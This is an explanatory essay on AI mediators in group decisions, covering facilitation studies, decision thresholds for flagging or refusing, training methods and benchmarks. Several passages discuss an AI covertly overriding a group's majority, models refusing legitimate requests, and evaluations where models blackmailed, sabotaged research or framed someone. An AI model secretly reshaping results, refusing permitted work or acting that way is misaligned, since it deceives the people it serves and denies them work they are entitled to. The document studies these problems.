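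A facilitator can influence a decision without choosing a rule or recommending anything. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 879 people who divided money among charities in groups of three, with $7,200 in real donations at stake. In each of three rounds, each member proposed a split among three charities, the group discussed it by text for five minutes, and each member then gave a final split. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the real donations. The first study, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators. The second, with 675, compared two styles of facilitator with no facilitator. One style mainly summarised the discussion, and the other looked for problems, such as agreement without reasons, and tried to fix them.

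AI facilitation did not significantly improve consensus in either study, though most groups agreed so closely that there was little room for improvement. But it did shift some money in the second study, where the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-fixing facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. In the transcripts, facilitators often restated a split that one member had proposed, including unusual ones. This may have shifted the money by making that split a starting point for everyone. The summarising facilitator also wrote more than the three members combined, 186 words per round to their 128.

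No group could have noticed this shift, because its members couldn't see how their discussion would have gone without the AI. A difference of a few points shows up only when someone compares many groups. Parisi and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis of nine charities, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figures. Nothing suggests that anyone designed the facilitators to disfavour that charity. But if summaries can move money by accident, a developer who wanted to move it could probably move more.

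Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many wrote that it made the discussion more inclusive. But members' contributions were about as unequal as before, and the average rating for feeling heard was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either style. So the fact that people like an AI mediator does not show that it left their decision unaffected.

### A facilitator that doesn't know the answer

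One way to limit steering is to keep the AI from knowing which option is better. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tried this with 138 groups of three, who had to pick the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each member saw six facts about each candidate, including two that nobody else saw, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate. The members had to pool what they knew to find the best one.

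The facilitator could read the chat but not the fact sheets. After a new message, one model scored three possible moves from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member, or arguing for an alternative. If the best score was above 70, a second model wrote the facilitator's message. Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed unanimously on the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

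This design limits steering but doesn't rule it out, because the AI learned about the candidates from the chat and had to choose which alternative to argue for. Still, it didn't know the correct result and so couldn't work towards it, which means the improvement must have come from how the groups discussed their choice.

The access case is similar if only the fifth colleague knows about the steps. An AI that asks the quietest member whether the group has missed anything could bring that fact out without knowing it or favouring the hotel. But if the colleague stays silent, an AI that hasn't seen the building's details can't raise the problem. The approach helps even less in the version of the case where the five aren't missing any facts. Córdova and colleagues also leave open whether their facilitator would help with decisions that have no correct answer.

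Participants rated the shared facilitator higher than the private one on all eight measures, and the difference was significant on seven. One person disliked that the private version "had different responses for every group member". An AI that writes to members separately has another way to override the majority unnoticed, because it can give each member a different picture of the discussion. Private messages seem better suited to asking about one person's needs than to arguing about the options.

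### Is covert reshaping ever justified?

The case for overriding the majority unnoticed is largely about tact. A considerate friend organising the trip might suggest the hotel so that the fifth colleague never has to sit through a discussion of their wheelchair. An AI that quietly ranked the hotel first would also spare everyone that discussion. Nobody would feel accused, and the other four would get a place they had rated 6. An open objection might embarrass the dissenter and still fail, since groups sometimes ignore an AI's advice.

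Some evidence also suggests that a model can pick a better rule than the usual default. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, built a system that finds the winner under each of six rules, predicts how people would rate each winner, and recommends the one with the best predicted ratings. They asked 284 people to rate recommendations for invented groups choosing a restaurant. On a scale from −3 to 3, the system averaged 0.82 for fairness, compared with 0.51 for the Additive rule and 0.61 for the best fixed rule, in which members take turns to choose. The overall fairness differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.068), although the system did significantly better than the Additive rule in groups divided into two camps.

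The raters in this study were outsiders with no vote in the group's decision. The result gives some support for fitting the rule to the group, but it doesn't support hiding the choice of rule, because a group could knowingly agree to use such a system.

The AI's position also differs from that of a tactful friend. The friend suggests the hotel, and the others can say they would rather have the lodge. The AI was asked for a count, so if it reports the hotel as the result, it gives the colleagues false information about their own preferences, and they have no reason to question it.

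Secrecy also prevents anyone from correcting the AI. It may have misread the reason for the fifth colleague's 0, and if it explained why it had preferred the hotel, one reply could correct the mistake. The four colleagues can't complain to the company about a change they never discovered, and the company may not learn of it either.

Even when the AI is right, the benefit to the dissenter may not last. The other four never learn that the lodge has steps or that steps are a problem. The next time they book without the AI, they may well choose another building their colleague can't enter.

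What seems to me decisive is that covert reshaping works equally well for worse purposes.

A travel company could have its assistant favour hotels that pay a commission, and the colleagues would receive the same message about the best fit for the group. If people accept secret changes made out of kindness, they can't tell those changes from ones made for profit. This objection applies even to an AI with excellent moral judgement, because the group can see only the result.

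An employee might face retaliation if a manager learned that they had objected to a plan. The AI can protect them by keeping the objection confidential, or by declining to help without giving its reasons. The group then has less information, but the AI doesn't have to report a false count.

### Keeping changes visible

The easiest remedy is for the group to agree on a rule before anyone gives a rating. In Du's audit, a short instruction from the user was enough to make the models ask instead of choosing. Most groups won't think to give one, so developers should make asking the default whenever common rules would pick different winners. The AI could also ask everyone about access needs before it lists any places. It would then leave the lodge off the list for a reason the whole group had accepted.

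The AI should also show the ratings themselves. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 271 people understood recommendations for invented groups in which one member's tastes differed from the rest. After six practice rounds, participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether a recommendation was correct. Those who saw the ratings but no explanation were right 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 91% with a sentence explaining the rule and 84% with a sentence and a chart, but explanations made no significant difference to understanding overall.

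Participants did much worse when they had to work out which change would alter the result, getting about 53% correct. A group that can see its ratings can therefore probably check a count, but may not realise that another rule would reverse the result. The AI should work out the result under each rule and show the two side by side.

Disclosing ratings can expose the dissenter. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (2021) includes a sample explanation for the Least Misery rule that names the user whose rating was lowest and therefore set the item's score. Removing the names would help in many groups, but not much in the access case, where everyone could guess who gave the lodge a 0. Before members rate anything, the AI can tell them what the others will see and let them raise a concern privately.

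Ratings don't reveal whether the AI has dropped an option or slanted a summary. The AI can keep the full list of options available, with a reason beside each one it has removed, and shuffle the order of the rest. It can also link each point in a summary to the messages it came from, so that a member who feels misrepresented can check quickly.

If the AI still thinks the agreed rule gives a bad result, it should say how it proposes to depart from the rule. In the access case it might write: "The lodge wins on total rating, 34 to 32. It has six steps and no ramp. The hotel wins if you go by the lowest rating. I suggest the hotel, but I haven't booked anything." The colleagues then know the result they asked for, why the AI doubts it, and what would change if they switched rules.

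The group also needs a way to reverse the change while it still matters. Restoring the original count does little good if the AI has already paid for a nonrefundable hotel. The majority can also use this option to book the lodge after all, so open reshaping may protect the fifth colleague no better than a flag would. I think the group should have the option anyway, because nobody gave the AI authority to decide where the five should stay.

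## How sure should the AI be before it flags or refuses?

Even an AI mediator that acts openly has to decide when to object, and it will rarely be certain that a group's choice is seriously wrong. One possible mistake is a missed wrong, where the AI carries out a seriously wrong choice without objecting. The other is a false override, where it overrides an acceptable choice. The intervention threshold is how probable a serious wrong must be before the AI moves from silence to a flag, or from a flag to a refusal. It depends on how bad each mistake would be.

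### Deriving the thresholds

Let p be the probability that the choice is seriously wrong. Suppose an intervention brings a benefit B if the choice is wrong and a cost C if it is acceptable. On average, it is worth making when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

If a mistaken intervention does as much harm as a justified one does good, the AI should intervene when it is more than 50% sure that intervening is justified. If a mistaken intervention does a quarter as much harm, the threshold drops to 20%.

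In medicine, the same formula gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe it as a major advance in medical decision-making that was never widely adopted in clinics. *PRISM* (2026) derives a similar rule for AI agents that offer help without being asked, but counts an offer as a false alarm if the user wouldn't accept it. By that standard, any objection to the five who want to blame the cleaner would be a false alarm. A mediator's designers need to judge a flag by whether the group's choice was wrong, whatever the group thought of the flag.

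The values below are invented for illustration.

| Response | If the choice is seriously wrong | If the choice is acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | 0 | 0 |
| Flag | +4 | −1 |
| Refuse | +8 | −12 |

Silence scores 0 because it is the baseline. Staying silent about a real wrong still does harm, but the table counts that harm as the benefit a flag or refusal would have brought. A correct flag scores half as much as a correct refusal because the group may ignore it. A mistaken refusal is worse than a mistaken flag because it obstructs people who were doing nothing wrong, while a flag only annoys them a little.

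On average, a flag is worth 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, and a refusal is worth 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12. Flagging is therefore better than silence when p is above 0.20, and refusing is better than silence when p is above 0.60.

The AI should refuse only when refusing is better than flagging, so 20p − 12 must exceed 5p − 1, which happens when p is above 11/15, or about 0.73. Refusing has a positive value once p is above 0.60, but flagging has a higher value until about 0.73. At p = 0.65, for example, a refusal is worth 1 and a flag is worth 2.25. With these values, the AI stays silent below 0.20, flags from 0.20 to about 0.73, and refuses above that. A high risk score is evidence that something may be wrong, but not that refusing would help more than flagging. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a control rule should compare each intervention's own advantage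 with its drawbacks.

The idea of a milder middle step is old. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for doctors choosing whether to withhold treatment, run a test, or treat straight away. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied similar reasoning to LookOut, a 1990s scheduling assistant that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange a meeting. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and drafted an appointment. A flag is like both the doctor's test and LookOut's question, since it does little harm when it is needless, and the AI may learn something from the group's answer.

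A flag is never the best response in hindsight, however. Silence would have been better if the choice was acceptable, and a refusal would have been better if it was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson that has the same structure. A doctor can give a patient a safe drug that mostly clears up a skin complaint. Of two other drugs, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, and she can't tell which is which. She should give the safe drug, even though she knows that one of the others is better. Likewise, the AI should flag at p = 0.5, because a flag is worth 1.5 on average, compared with 0 for silence and −2 for a refusal.

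Telling a model how serious each kind of mistake would be doesn't guarantee that it will use that information when it decides. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave six small open models cases such as a student who might drop out. The models estimated the probability of the event, then read how serious each kind of mistake would be and chose whether to act. When they answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Their probability estimates also shifted after they read about the mistakes, although the evidence was the same. Frontier models do better, but a developer could avoid the problem by having the model estimate the probability before it sees that information and using ordinary code to compare the estimate with the threshold.

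### When serious wrongs are rare

Suppose 2% of group choices are seriously wrong, and a detector catches 90% of them but raises a false alarm on 5% of acceptable choices. Out of 1,000 choices, 20 are seriously wrong and the detector catches 18. It also raises an alarm on 49 of the 980 acceptable ones. About 27% of its alarms (18 of 67) are therefore correct, which supports a flag but not a refusal.

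With the values above, flagging all 67 choices would be worth 18 × 4 − 49 = 23 in total. Refusing all 67 would be worth 18 × 8 − 49 × 12 = −444, so the groups would be much better off with an AI that never intervened. The right response to the same detector's output depends on how common serious wrongs are.

| Share of choices that are seriously wrong | Share of alarms that are right | Best response to an alarm |
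| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 8% | Silence |
| 2% | 27% | Flag |
| 10% | 67% | Flag |
| 20% | 82% | Refuse |

A developer who tested this detector on a set of plans, half of them seriously wrong, might overestimate its reliability, because 95% of its alarms would be correct. In real chats, where 2% of plans are seriously wrong, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.7% before its alarms justified refusing. Alternatively, the developer could add a second check with the same accuracy, since 87% of the plans that set off both would be seriously wrong. That figure holds only if the two checks make independent mistakes, so a person would usually be a better second check than another copy of the same model.

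Robotics researchers have run into a similar difficulty. *RESCUE* (2026) compared the costs of acting on and ignoring alarms from monitors that watch robots. With capable robots, no monitor had a clearly lower cost than never intervening. Having the robot try a scripted recovery, instead of stopping it and resetting the task, cut the excess cost by a factor of between 3 and 13, but still didn't establish a benefit. With thresholds chosen to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and intervention raised no alarms on new data. A milder response makes false alarms less harmful, but a detector still has to be good for acting on its alarms to be worthwhile.

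### What moves the thresholds

Severity lowers both thresholds. If the possible harm is ten times as bad, a right flag is worth 40 and a right refusal 80. With the penalties for mistakes unchanged, the AI should flag above 2.4% and refuse above 22%. But if the harm is a thousand times as bad, the refusal threshold falls to 0.3%, and the AI might refuse to plan any trip that involved driving. Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes dominate a decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard ways to avoid it are to ignore very small probabilities or to limit how much any outcome can count. Both have drawbacks. For example, ignoring small probabilities is a problem for an AI that advises thousands of groups, because small risks add up. A developer could let severity lower the flag threshold freely, since needless flags do little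 harm, but limit how far it lowers the refusal threshold.

The AI should consider whether the group could undo the booking and whether it could undo a refusal. If the group can cancel the lodge tomorrow, refusing to book it today gains little. If the last rooms will be gone by tomorrow, a mistaken refusal does more harm than usual. *SOMA* (2026), a system in which one model monitors another as it reasons, treats a takeover as the one intervention from which the monitored model can't recover. It sets a separate threshold for each kind of behaviour by counting how many tasks go from correct to wrong when the monitor intervenes. An AI mediator could similarly have one threshold for false accusations and another for unfair bookings.

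The probability of serious wrong, p, depends partly on who would suffer the harm. Consent removes the wrong, so the AI shouldn't treat the probability that a willing climber gets hurt as p. Dissenters and outsiders haven't consented. For risks that people do accept, philosophers disagree about whose attitude to risk should count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lara Buchak argues for judging the possible effects on someone by that person's own attitude to risk, while Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more cautious on someone else's behalf. An AI that plans a climb for adults who can speak for themselves has little reason to be more cautious than they are.

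How sure the AI should be also depends on whether it would commit the wrong itself. Many moral theories include agent-centred constraints, which give you a stronger reason not to lie than to prevent other people's lies. On such a theory, the AI needs a lower p to refuse to write a doubtful accusation than to interfere with one that a member wrote.

A group that can easily manage without the AI loses less from a false refusal. If that loss falls from 12 to 3, the refusal threshold drops from 0.73 to 0.33. But such a group can also go ahead with a seriously wrong choice after the AI refuses. If that reduces the value of a right refusal from 8 to 5, the threshold rises to 0.67. When the AI holds the only login, its refusals prevent more wrongs but also do more damage when they are mistaken.

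Human review adds a step between flagging and refusing. Suppose sending a plan to a reviewer scores 6 if the plan is seriously wrong and −3 if it is acceptable. The AI should then flag the plan when the probability that it is seriously wrong is between 0.20 and 0.50, ask for a review between 0.50 and about 0.82, and refuse only above that. The reviewer needs to be someone who didn't vote for the plan, and a group like five friends planning a weekend will usually have no such person. Sharing a private chat with a reviewer also has drawbacks.

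An AI mediator's own uncertainty is a poor trigger for flagging or refusing. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers decision aids that withhold a prediction, or mark it with a warning, when the model is unsure. That makes sense for predictions, but a mediator built the same way would be most likely to intervene when it saw a 50% chance that the majority's choice was unethical, and would do nothing when it was 99% sure that it was.

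### The thresholds in the three cases

In the access case, the AI doesn't know at first whether the four colleagues have noticed the steps, or whether the fifth wants to come. Suppose it puts p at 0.4. A flag is then worth 1 and a refusal −4, so it should mention the steps. If the fifth colleague then replies privately that they would rather stay at home, p falls close to 0 and the AI can book the lodge. If it turns out that the four knew all along and the fifth wants to come, p may pass 0.73, and the AI can decline to make the booking. The four can still book it themselves, which limits the harm if the AI has misjudged them. If the only accessible hotel is two hours from the client, people can reasonably disagree about what is fair, so the AI has no basis for putting p much above 0.5 and should only flag the problem.

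In the climb case, the wrong would be someone risking their life without knowing the danger or without feeling free to stay at home. Suppose the AI puts the chance of this, p, at 5%, and the harm is ten times as bad as in the original table. The AI should flag but not refuse, because 5% is above the 2.4% threshold for flagging and far below the 22% threshold for refusing. Once all four confirm that they have read the avalanche forecast and still want to go, p falls close to 0 and the AI should book the hut, even though the climb is as dangerous as before.

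Serious wrongs are rare, but the evidence against the five who want to blame the cleaner is strong, because they have said in the chat that they damaged the room. If 2% of plans are seriously wrong, the odds start at 1 to 49. To raise p to 0.99, the evidence must be about 4,900 times as likely in a real plot as in an innocent conversation. An alarm from the detector above is only 18 times as likely, but a plain admission followed by a request for a false message may well be strong enough. If the AI suspects a joke or a script for the office party, it can ask one question. At 0.99, a refusal is worth 7.8 and a flag at most 3.95, and probably less here, since the five would learn nothing new from it.

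### Are rights costs to trade?

The table implies that enough convenience for a group could outweigh a false accusation. Many people would reject this because they think the cleaner's moral claim not to be blamed doesn't weaken when more people would benefit from blaming her.

A developer can respect that view by prohibiting the AI from ever writing an accusation it knows to be false, however much the group would benefit. But the AI will often be unsure whether the prohibition applies. Suppose a group asks it to write a complaint that the cleaner left a window open, and one member sounds doubtful. If the prohibition applied only when the AI was certain, it would hardly ever apply, but applying it whenever there was any risk of error would prevent the AI from helping anyone complain about anything.

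The natural compromise is a cut-off, such as a 1% chance that the accusation is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any particular number looks arbitrary and that acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If 1,000 groups each ask for a complaint with a 0.9% chance of being false, the cut-off lets the AI write them all, and it will almost certainly accuse somebody falsely. Some philosophers reply that the limit should apply to the risk each person faces, but many small risks to one person can also add up to an unacceptable one.

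Human institutions have this problem too, since any large system of criminal courts will eventually convict an innocent person. Sven Ove Hansson answers that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Help with honest complaints could meet this standard, because the cleaner runs a small risk of a mistaken complaint against her but can also get help with complaints of her own. She gains nothing from a system that writes deliberate lies about her.

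Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, shows how to derive a cut-off without putting a price on the right. In his example, you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. You can't remember, and you can't reach her. Assume that keeping a promise is better than any ordinary benefit, and that breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. If the chance that you promised is 50%, then:

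- painting has a 50% chance of keeping a promise, and the game has none;
- each has a 50% chance of turning out at least as well as a game you were free to attend;
- painting has no chance of breaking a promise, and the game has a 50% chance.

Painting does at least as well as the game on every line, however much you would enjoy the game, so painting is the better choice. Below 50%, the game has the better chance on the middle line, and the argument is no longer enough to decide between them.

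If the same reasoning applies to a prohibition on false accusations, the AI should decline to write an accusation that is at least 50% likely to be false, even though under the cost table it would flag the problem and carry on until the probability reached 73%. The 50% is best treated as an upper limit, because Tarsney's argument doesn't show that it is acceptable to write an accusation with a 40% chance of being false, and most people would think it plainly isn't. Some other philosophers cap how much ordinary benefits can count. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving lives never counts for more than 100, while killing an innocent person counts for −1,000. No number of lives saved then justifies killing an innocent person for certain, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10%. A prohibition on false accusations with the same proportions would be much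 stricter than Tarsney's limit.

### Can a moral judgement have a probability?

The number p combines uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about morality. Whether the four knew about the steps is a factual question, so an estimate of 70% makes sense. It is less clear what it means to be 70% sure that leaving a colleague behind is unfair when you know all the facts. Some philosophers hold that doubts about basic moral principles do not affect what anyone ought to do. Others have proposed ways to act on such doubts, and the access case with the distant hotel shows how these proposals differ.

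Suppose the AI is 55% confident in a moral view that says four long daily journeys justify choosing the lodge, and 45% confident in one that says excluding the colleague is a serious injustice. One method is to follow the more probable view. The AI would then book the lodge without raising a concern, ignoring a 45% chance of serious injustice.

Another method weighs each view by its probability and by how much is at stake if it is true. This gives weight to the possible injustice, but someone has to decide how much the journeys matter on the first view compared with the exclusion on the second, and neither view provides a common scale. Philosophers have also borrowed methods from voting theory that need only each view's ranking of the options, but rankings leave out how much is at stake. An AI could also be unsure which of these methods is right, and then unsure how to handle that uncertainty.

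A mediator can work without solving this problem. Few moral views count it as a grave wrong to mention politely that some steps would exclude someone, while several count staying silent about an exclusion as one. Moral uncertainty therefore gives the AI a reason to flag. Refusals are different because some moral views count it as a serious wrong for an assistant to override adults on a contested question. A developer could reserve refusals for acts that very different moral views all count as wrong, such as framing an innocent person, and have the AI only flag the rest.

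Nobody can precisely measure the probability that a plan is morally wrong, so when the AI's estimate is near a threshold, it should choose the milder response. Developers can at least test whether the AI's stated probabilities match how often independent people judge such plans to be wrong.

### Who sets the costs?

The original table assigns a penalty of 12 to a false refusal. If a developer lowers the penalty to 4, the AI refuses when its confidence is above 0.43, and if the developer raises it to 30, the threshold becomes 0.88. Commercial pressures could push the penalty either way, and the developer could describe its choice as a technical setting.

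An AI mediator with no stated costs will probably still act as if it had some, and nobody will be able to inspect them. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details in half of their problems. The correct response to those problems was to give a probability, name what was missing and make no decision. When asked for a direct answer, the untrained models identified the missing costs, or recognized that none were missing, in only 11% to 43% of cases.

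The group could set the thresholds itself. Horvitz let LookOut's users enter their own values for each outcome or choose the two thresholds directly. In the medical model of Djulbegovic and colleagues, doubling the weight a patient gives to the harms of treatment doubles the threshold for accepting it. Climbers could similarly tell the AI to mention avalanche warnings and leave out lectures about risk. They should do this before a decision comes up, because otherwise a majority could raise the threshold to silence an objection it had just heard. The AI could also let any member privately ask for earlier flags about their own needs, which would help the fifth colleague without requiring the other four to agree. But a group shouldn't set the threshold that protects an outsider, because the five who damaged the room would set it at 100%.

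Thresholds that protect outsiders have to come from somewhere else, and public input is one possibility. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which opinions might differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. When a model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

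Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company kept the final say and didn't check the finished proposals with the participants. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its chain of command, which are the rules that protect the cleaner.

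The consultation doesn't measure how bad a mediator's needless refusals are compared with the false accusations it fails to prevent. Participants judged individual answers without weighing one principle against another, as OpenAI acknowledges, and setting a threshold requires that kind of weighing. A future consultation, which should include cleaners, could ask people how many needless refusals they would accept to prevent one false accusation. If the mediator's only alternative is silence, someone who answers three is in effect choosing to have it refuse when the chance of a false accusation is above 25%. An answer of one puts the threshold at 50%.

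## How can a model be trained and tested to intervene at the right point?

Writing down thresholds for flagging and refusing doesn't ensure that an AI mediator will follow them, because a language model's behaviour comes mostly from its training. That training usually assumes a single user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that ordinary training data puts every instruction in one user role, and that training on human preferences typically reduces them to one reward score. In the interfaces they tested, the model receives messages from several people as one user's text with names in it. So a mediator has probably had little practice at distinguishing four people who agree from one person who repeats a request four times.

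### What the group's approval would teach

Developers often improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model tries out replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the scores come from the group's own ratings, the larger faction decides what the model learns.

Suppose the AI can either book the lodge at once or flag the steps first, and each colleague rates its reply from 0 to 10. The four who want the lodge give the booking 8 and the flag 6. The fifth gives the booking 2 and the flag 9. The booking averages 6.8 and the flag 6.6. The model learns to give whichever reply scores higher, so it may end up booking almost every time. Without one of the four, the flag would average 6.75 and the booking 6.5. One more person who likes the lodge therefore changes which reply the model learns to give, although nothing about the steps or the wheelchair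 has changed.

A developer can avoid this and give the cleaner's interests some weight by getting the scores from people outside the group who know the facts, including anything the dissenter told the AI privately.

### From written principles to graded responses

Training for graduated responses could go like this:

1. The developer writes principles for when to stay silent, flag or refuse, and gives the reason for each.
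2. A model turns the principles into many group conversations.
3. A model drafts a reply to each conversation, compares it with the relevant principle and rewrites it.
4. The developer trains the mediator to imitate the rewritten replies.
5. The mediator practises on new conversations, and reinforcement learning rewards it according to how well its response fits the case.

In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026), researchers told some models in a group only to respect minority opinions. They told others the reason, which is that when minorities choose silence, "the group loses its most vital information". A mediator that knows only the rule might keep pressing the fifth colleague's case after they have said they would rather stay home. Knowing the reason would help it see that it can stop, because the group now has the information.

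*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that explaining the reasons for good behavior in training examples helps. The researchers tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a very similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then produced new examples using extra instructions that led the model to explain its ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%.

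Those instructions nearly describe a flag, since the model was to argue openly against a rule it found unjust while "ultimately defaulting to humans to make the final decision".

Another training set worked just as well with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Its users had the dilemmas and asked the AI for advice, and Claude wrote the AI's considered answers by a process much like steps 2 and 3 above. When the researchers skipped the final rewrite against Anthropic's written principles, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of runs, compared with about 1% for the full process. So a developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on revising replies before collecting more.

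This advice data resembles a mediator's work because the decision belongs to people and the AI comments on it. But those users had asked for help with an ethical problem, unlike colleagues who ask for a booking. The main tests also measured whether the AI itself did something terrible, so they provide little evidence about whether it would object to harmless plans.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting training examples with a preference model, which predicts the replies that people will prefer. This worked even worse than removing the examples in which the AI misbehaved. They believe the preference model's predictions were a poor guide to appropriate behaviour in these dilemmas.

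The reward in step 5 depends heavily on the mix of practice cases. With the values used earlier to derive the thresholds, a flag earns 4 if the group's choice is seriously wrong and loses 1 if it is acceptable. A model that flags everything earns an average of 1.5 per conversation if half the practice conversations contain a serious wrong, but loses an average of 0.9 if only 2% do. A developer who trains mostly on dilemmas because they are more interesting may therefore produce a model that flags too often. Ordinary plans, such as hotel bookings, need to make up most of the practice or count for most of the reward.

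### Does the training carry over?

A mediator that learns to point out when a venue has steps might still say nothing when a team books its only dinner during a colleague's religious fast. The developer wanted it to notice when a plan excludes someone, but it would have learned only to check buildings for steps.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) cautions that alignment training often generalises poorly. Lindsey, who leads work at Anthropic on what happens inside models, reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues saw this when they trained directly on cases like their test. Scores on the test improved, but separate audits found no less misbehaviour. Training on advice, on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs generalised better. With a large set of documents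 and stories, the blackmail rate in one test fell from 65% to 19%, which is still high.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic notes that the team did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models normally go through.

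All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could tell when a method was working. No comparable benchmark measures how often a mediator overrides the majority wrongly or lets an unethical decision stand, so anyone training one has to build that test first.

### Learning to hand a decision back

Researchers have a separate family of methods, called learning to defer, for training a system to pass some cases to a human expert. Each training example contains a case, the correct answer and the answer the expert gave. The system learns to answer cases itself and also to predict where the expert would do better. Let m be the model's chance of being right about a particular case, h the expert's chance, and k the cost of asking, on the same scale. The system should defer when

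h − k > m.

Suppose an accessibility adviser is right about 90% of disputes over access, the model is right about 75%, and the drawbacks of asking the adviser are equivalent to losing 5 percentage points of accuracy. The model should ask, because the adviser's accuracy minus that loss is 85%, which is still higher than its own. If the model is 99% likely to be right that an accusation is false, it has no reason to ask anyone.

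The method fits a mediator badly if the "expert" is the group itself. Suppose 98% of groups' choices are acceptable. A system that looked only at this average would treat every group as 98% reliable and leave nearly every decision to the group, including the plan to blame the cleaner. It would need to learn which features of a case make a group unreliable, for example that all five members escape blame if somebody outside the chat is blamed instead. To learn this, it needs training examples in which independent people have judged the group's choice.

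Reliability also changes over time. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) criticise most earlier work for assuming that it doesn't. Their system takes the expert's recent record into account, so it can defer less to a tired radiologist, for instance. They tested it on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection, where researchers have correct answers to check against. A team's past decisions about fairness rarely have such answers, so a mediator that adjusted its trust in the team after every vote might only be learning how often the team agreed with it.

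An AI can also avoid a decision by handing it back to the group. If it says only "this one is up to you", the four colleagues learn nothing about the steps. Training should reward the AI for flagging the fact that made it hesitate when it returns the decision.

### What existing tests cover

Several benchmarks test parts of a mediator's job. Muses-Bench comes closest to having a real group. Yang and colleagues introduced it in April 2026 and have since extended it to 26 models. In one of its three scenarios, people of different rank give conflicting instructions, and the AI must list the requests it accepts. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to new model development while an engineer asks to continue. The AI loses points for accepting requests it should reject and for rejecting requests it should accept. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol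 both scored 96.9, and GPT-5.4 scored 74.4.

The other scenarios involve guarding confidential information and finding a meeting time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. The best model found a valid meeting time in 80.1% of cases.

Yang and colleagues describe a multi-user assistant as choosing the action a with the highest value of

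w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

among the actions that the rules permit. U is how well the action serves a user, and w is that user's weight. The benchmark fixes the weights and rules in advance. As its designers acknowledge, it tests whether models follow explicit authority rules, leaving general preference aggregation to future work. Five friends planning a climb have no chief executive. In the cleaner case, the sum has no term for the cleaner, so only a rule about permitted actions could protect her. A model could get full marks by obeying a manager who wants to leave the fifth colleague behind.

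*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces a second benchmark, PrincipalBench, which separates justified refusals from reflexive ones. In its 75 conversations, the AI represents one person while dealing with another whose interests may differ. For example, it might be selling a car for someone while the buyer tries to learn the seller's lowest price. The AI can fail by revealing the price, giving in to pressure, or refusing its own client's legitimate requests.

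Nine of 13 models failed in at most about 20% of runs. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, and GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%. On the main set of items, those three refused legitimate requests in 67% of runs and leaked secrets in only 3%, so a test that counted only leaks would have made them look like the safest models. Li and Shi tried better prompts, training on a stronger model's outputs and reinforcement learning, but reducing one kind of failure kept making the other worse.

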